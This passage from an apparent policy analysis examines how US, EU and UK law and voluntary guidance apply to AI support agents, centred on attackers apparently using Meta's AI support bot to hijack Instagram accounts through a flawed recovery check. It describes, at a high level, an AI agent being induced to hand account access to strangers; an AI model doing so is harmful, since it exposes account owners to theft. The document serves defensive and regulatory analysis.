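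It is less clear whether Section 230 protects an agent's replies. The law does not protect a company that helped create the content, and the operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and supplies its documents. A company could argue that the model draws on other people's text and responds to the user's prompts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated text would fall outside the law's protection, but the court did not decide the point. No US appeals court appears to have ruled on actions taken by an AI agent.

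The outcome of a lawsuit can depend on how victims frame their claim. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency to scams shown on hijacked channels sued the platform. A California appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because they were based on the scammers' videos, but it let them revise their claim about the verification badges that YouTube itself had displayed.

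### Voluntary guidance

Government agencies publish advice that is much more specific than the statutes, but companies are not required to follow it. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA, advise developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger and to log its inputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

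In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC recommends using ordinary code to limit what an agent can do, and reducing the agent's access when it reads text from outsiders. This follows the principle of least privilege, which says a program should have only the access its task requires. Under this principle, a support agent would have no more power over an account than the person messaging it.

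The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), also voluntary, recommends that developers make human oversight possible and log what users and the system do. Human approval suits rare actions with serious consequences better than routine ones, because an employee who has to approve hundreds of reset requests a day is likely to stop reading them.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that companies let users appeal to a person who can override an AI system's decisions. In early 2026, NIST began work on standards specifically for agents.

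The most useful NIST document for the Instagram case, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), hardly concerns AI. Under these guidelines, a service should send recovery codes to an address it has already validated and notify the owner when someone recovers the account. US federal agencies have to follow the guidelines, but companies do not.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A regulator deciding whether security was "appropriate" or whether a practice was "unfair" will look at what competent companies do, and published advice makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody foresaw the problem.

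### The Instagram takeovers under these rules

| Rule | Did the takeovers trigger it? | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 32–34 | Yes, if any victims were in the EU | How many were, and how Meta had tested the check |
| DSA, Articles 34–35 | Possibly, as part of Meta's risk assessment | Whether Meta assessed the tool before launch |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Probably, where national law was in force | Ireland's law at the time |
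| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | No, it began three months later | Whether the recovery service counts as part of the app |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Nothing important |
| State breach laws | Yes, or close enough for Meta to notify | Whether the thieves "acquired" protected data |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Possibly | Whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm |

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, Meta would find it hard to argue that comparing two email addresses was too expensive or beyond current technology. It could more plausibly argue that it had a check that failed because of a bug. But Article 32 also requires companies to test their security regularly, so Meta would have to show what testing it did and explain why its monitoring missed the thefts for 45 days.

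The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, so the six weeks before 31 May don't count toward the deadline. If Europeans were among the victims, Meta had until about 3 June to notify the Irish commission. It wrote to American attorneys general on 5 June. Data protection authorities don't normally publish the notices they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta met the European deadline.

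An FTC case would probably be about who could have prevented the harm. Meta could point out that multi-factor authentication was free and stopped the attackers. The commission could reply that users had no reason to expect the company to give a stranger access to their account. The commission's argument seems stronger, because users can protect themselves against a stolen password but can't see how Meta's recovery system works. The tool's benefits don't help Meta much either, because a working check would barely have inconvenienced customers who still had access to their registered mailbox.

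Meta may also have a problem with Article 12 of the DSA, which requires a contact route that doesn't depend solely on automated tools. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person. If that was also true of users in Europe, it is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

No regulator appears to have announced a case over the takeovers in the six months since. The Irish commission's earlier case against Meta suggests that six months is too short to tell whether one is planned.

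### No duty to report that a takeover was political

None of these laws required Meta to tell a government that hijacked accounts had shown pro-Iranian images. The Maine Attorney General's form has fields for dates, numbers and the type of breach, which Meta listed as "Other". The public learned about the images from screenshots and articles such as Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026).

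The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning of an incident to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited flaw must include any information the manufacturer has about the attacker. Neither law requires companies to report the attacker's motive. Article 18 of the DSA requires platforms to alert the police to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but a slogan on a hijacked page would rarely qualify.

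A reporting duty would let investigators compare a takeover with other attacks while the logs still exist. But companies would have to guess at motives from a few pictures, and the Instagram case shows that pictures prove little. Users could also object to a platform giving their data to a government because of the platform's opinion about their politics. US law limits what communications providers may give the government voluntarily, with exceptions such as emergencies and protecting the provider's own service.

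A narrower duty would cover facts instead of motives. For example, the law could require a platform to report quickly that someone had hijacked an official's account and to preserve the conversation logs. At present, nothing requires a company to keep a support agent's logs for a minimum period. The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems.

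### Who should carry the burden?

Supporters of binding security duties argue that customers can't inspect an agent before they depend on it, and that a company bears only part of the harm when its agent fails. FDD puts the larger burden on companies and wants platforms to make multi-factor authentication the default, give agents the minimum access they need, and pass unusual requests to trained staff.

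FDD would also bar agents from changing sensitive account data unless the user is logged in. That would have stopped the Instagram thefts, but it would also stop agents from resetting passwords for people who are locked out. Sending reset links only to an address already on file would have been enough to stop the thefts, with less inconvenience to users. Multi-factor authentication by default would also lead more people to need account recovery, the process that failed in the thefts, because some people lose their phones.

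Opponents of new mandates can point to delays under the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the promised standards by October 2026. Lawmakers then postponed the rules that depended on the standards. A mandate can also fail to address the actual fault. Meta's system was already supposed to check the address, so a law requiring a check would have changed little unless it also required testing.

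Others would let companies choose their own safeguards and make them pay damages when those safeguards fail. This avoids technical rules that go out of date and covers small companies that no regulator inspects. But a single hijacked account is seldom worth a lawsuit, and the harm is hard to value in money. Hacked Facebook users lost the first round of their case in January 2026 because they could not identify a promise that Meta had broken.

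EU law is about to make such claims easier. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including online services, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability. Compensation covers lost or corrupted personal data, so the directive could help someone whose photographs disappeared with their account more than someone whose messages a spy had only read.

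The argument for voluntary standards is that attacks on agents change quickly, and engineers can revise a standard in months while a statute takes years. The attorneys general's letter gives reason to doubt this approach. They asked Meta in 2024 for better authentication and more staff, but in 2026 multi-factor authentication was still optional, and Meta planned to recommend it to the victims after the breach.

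A state can sanction foreign hackers while its regulators make companies fix their account recovery, since the two don't compete for the same resources. Some would focus only on the governments behind the attacks, because few companies can withstand an intelligence service and punishing the victim of a crime seems unfair. Indictments and sanctions make sense against a state that funds a group like Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, but they don't help when nobody knows who the attacker is. Most of the people who used the Instagram method probably had no government behind them.
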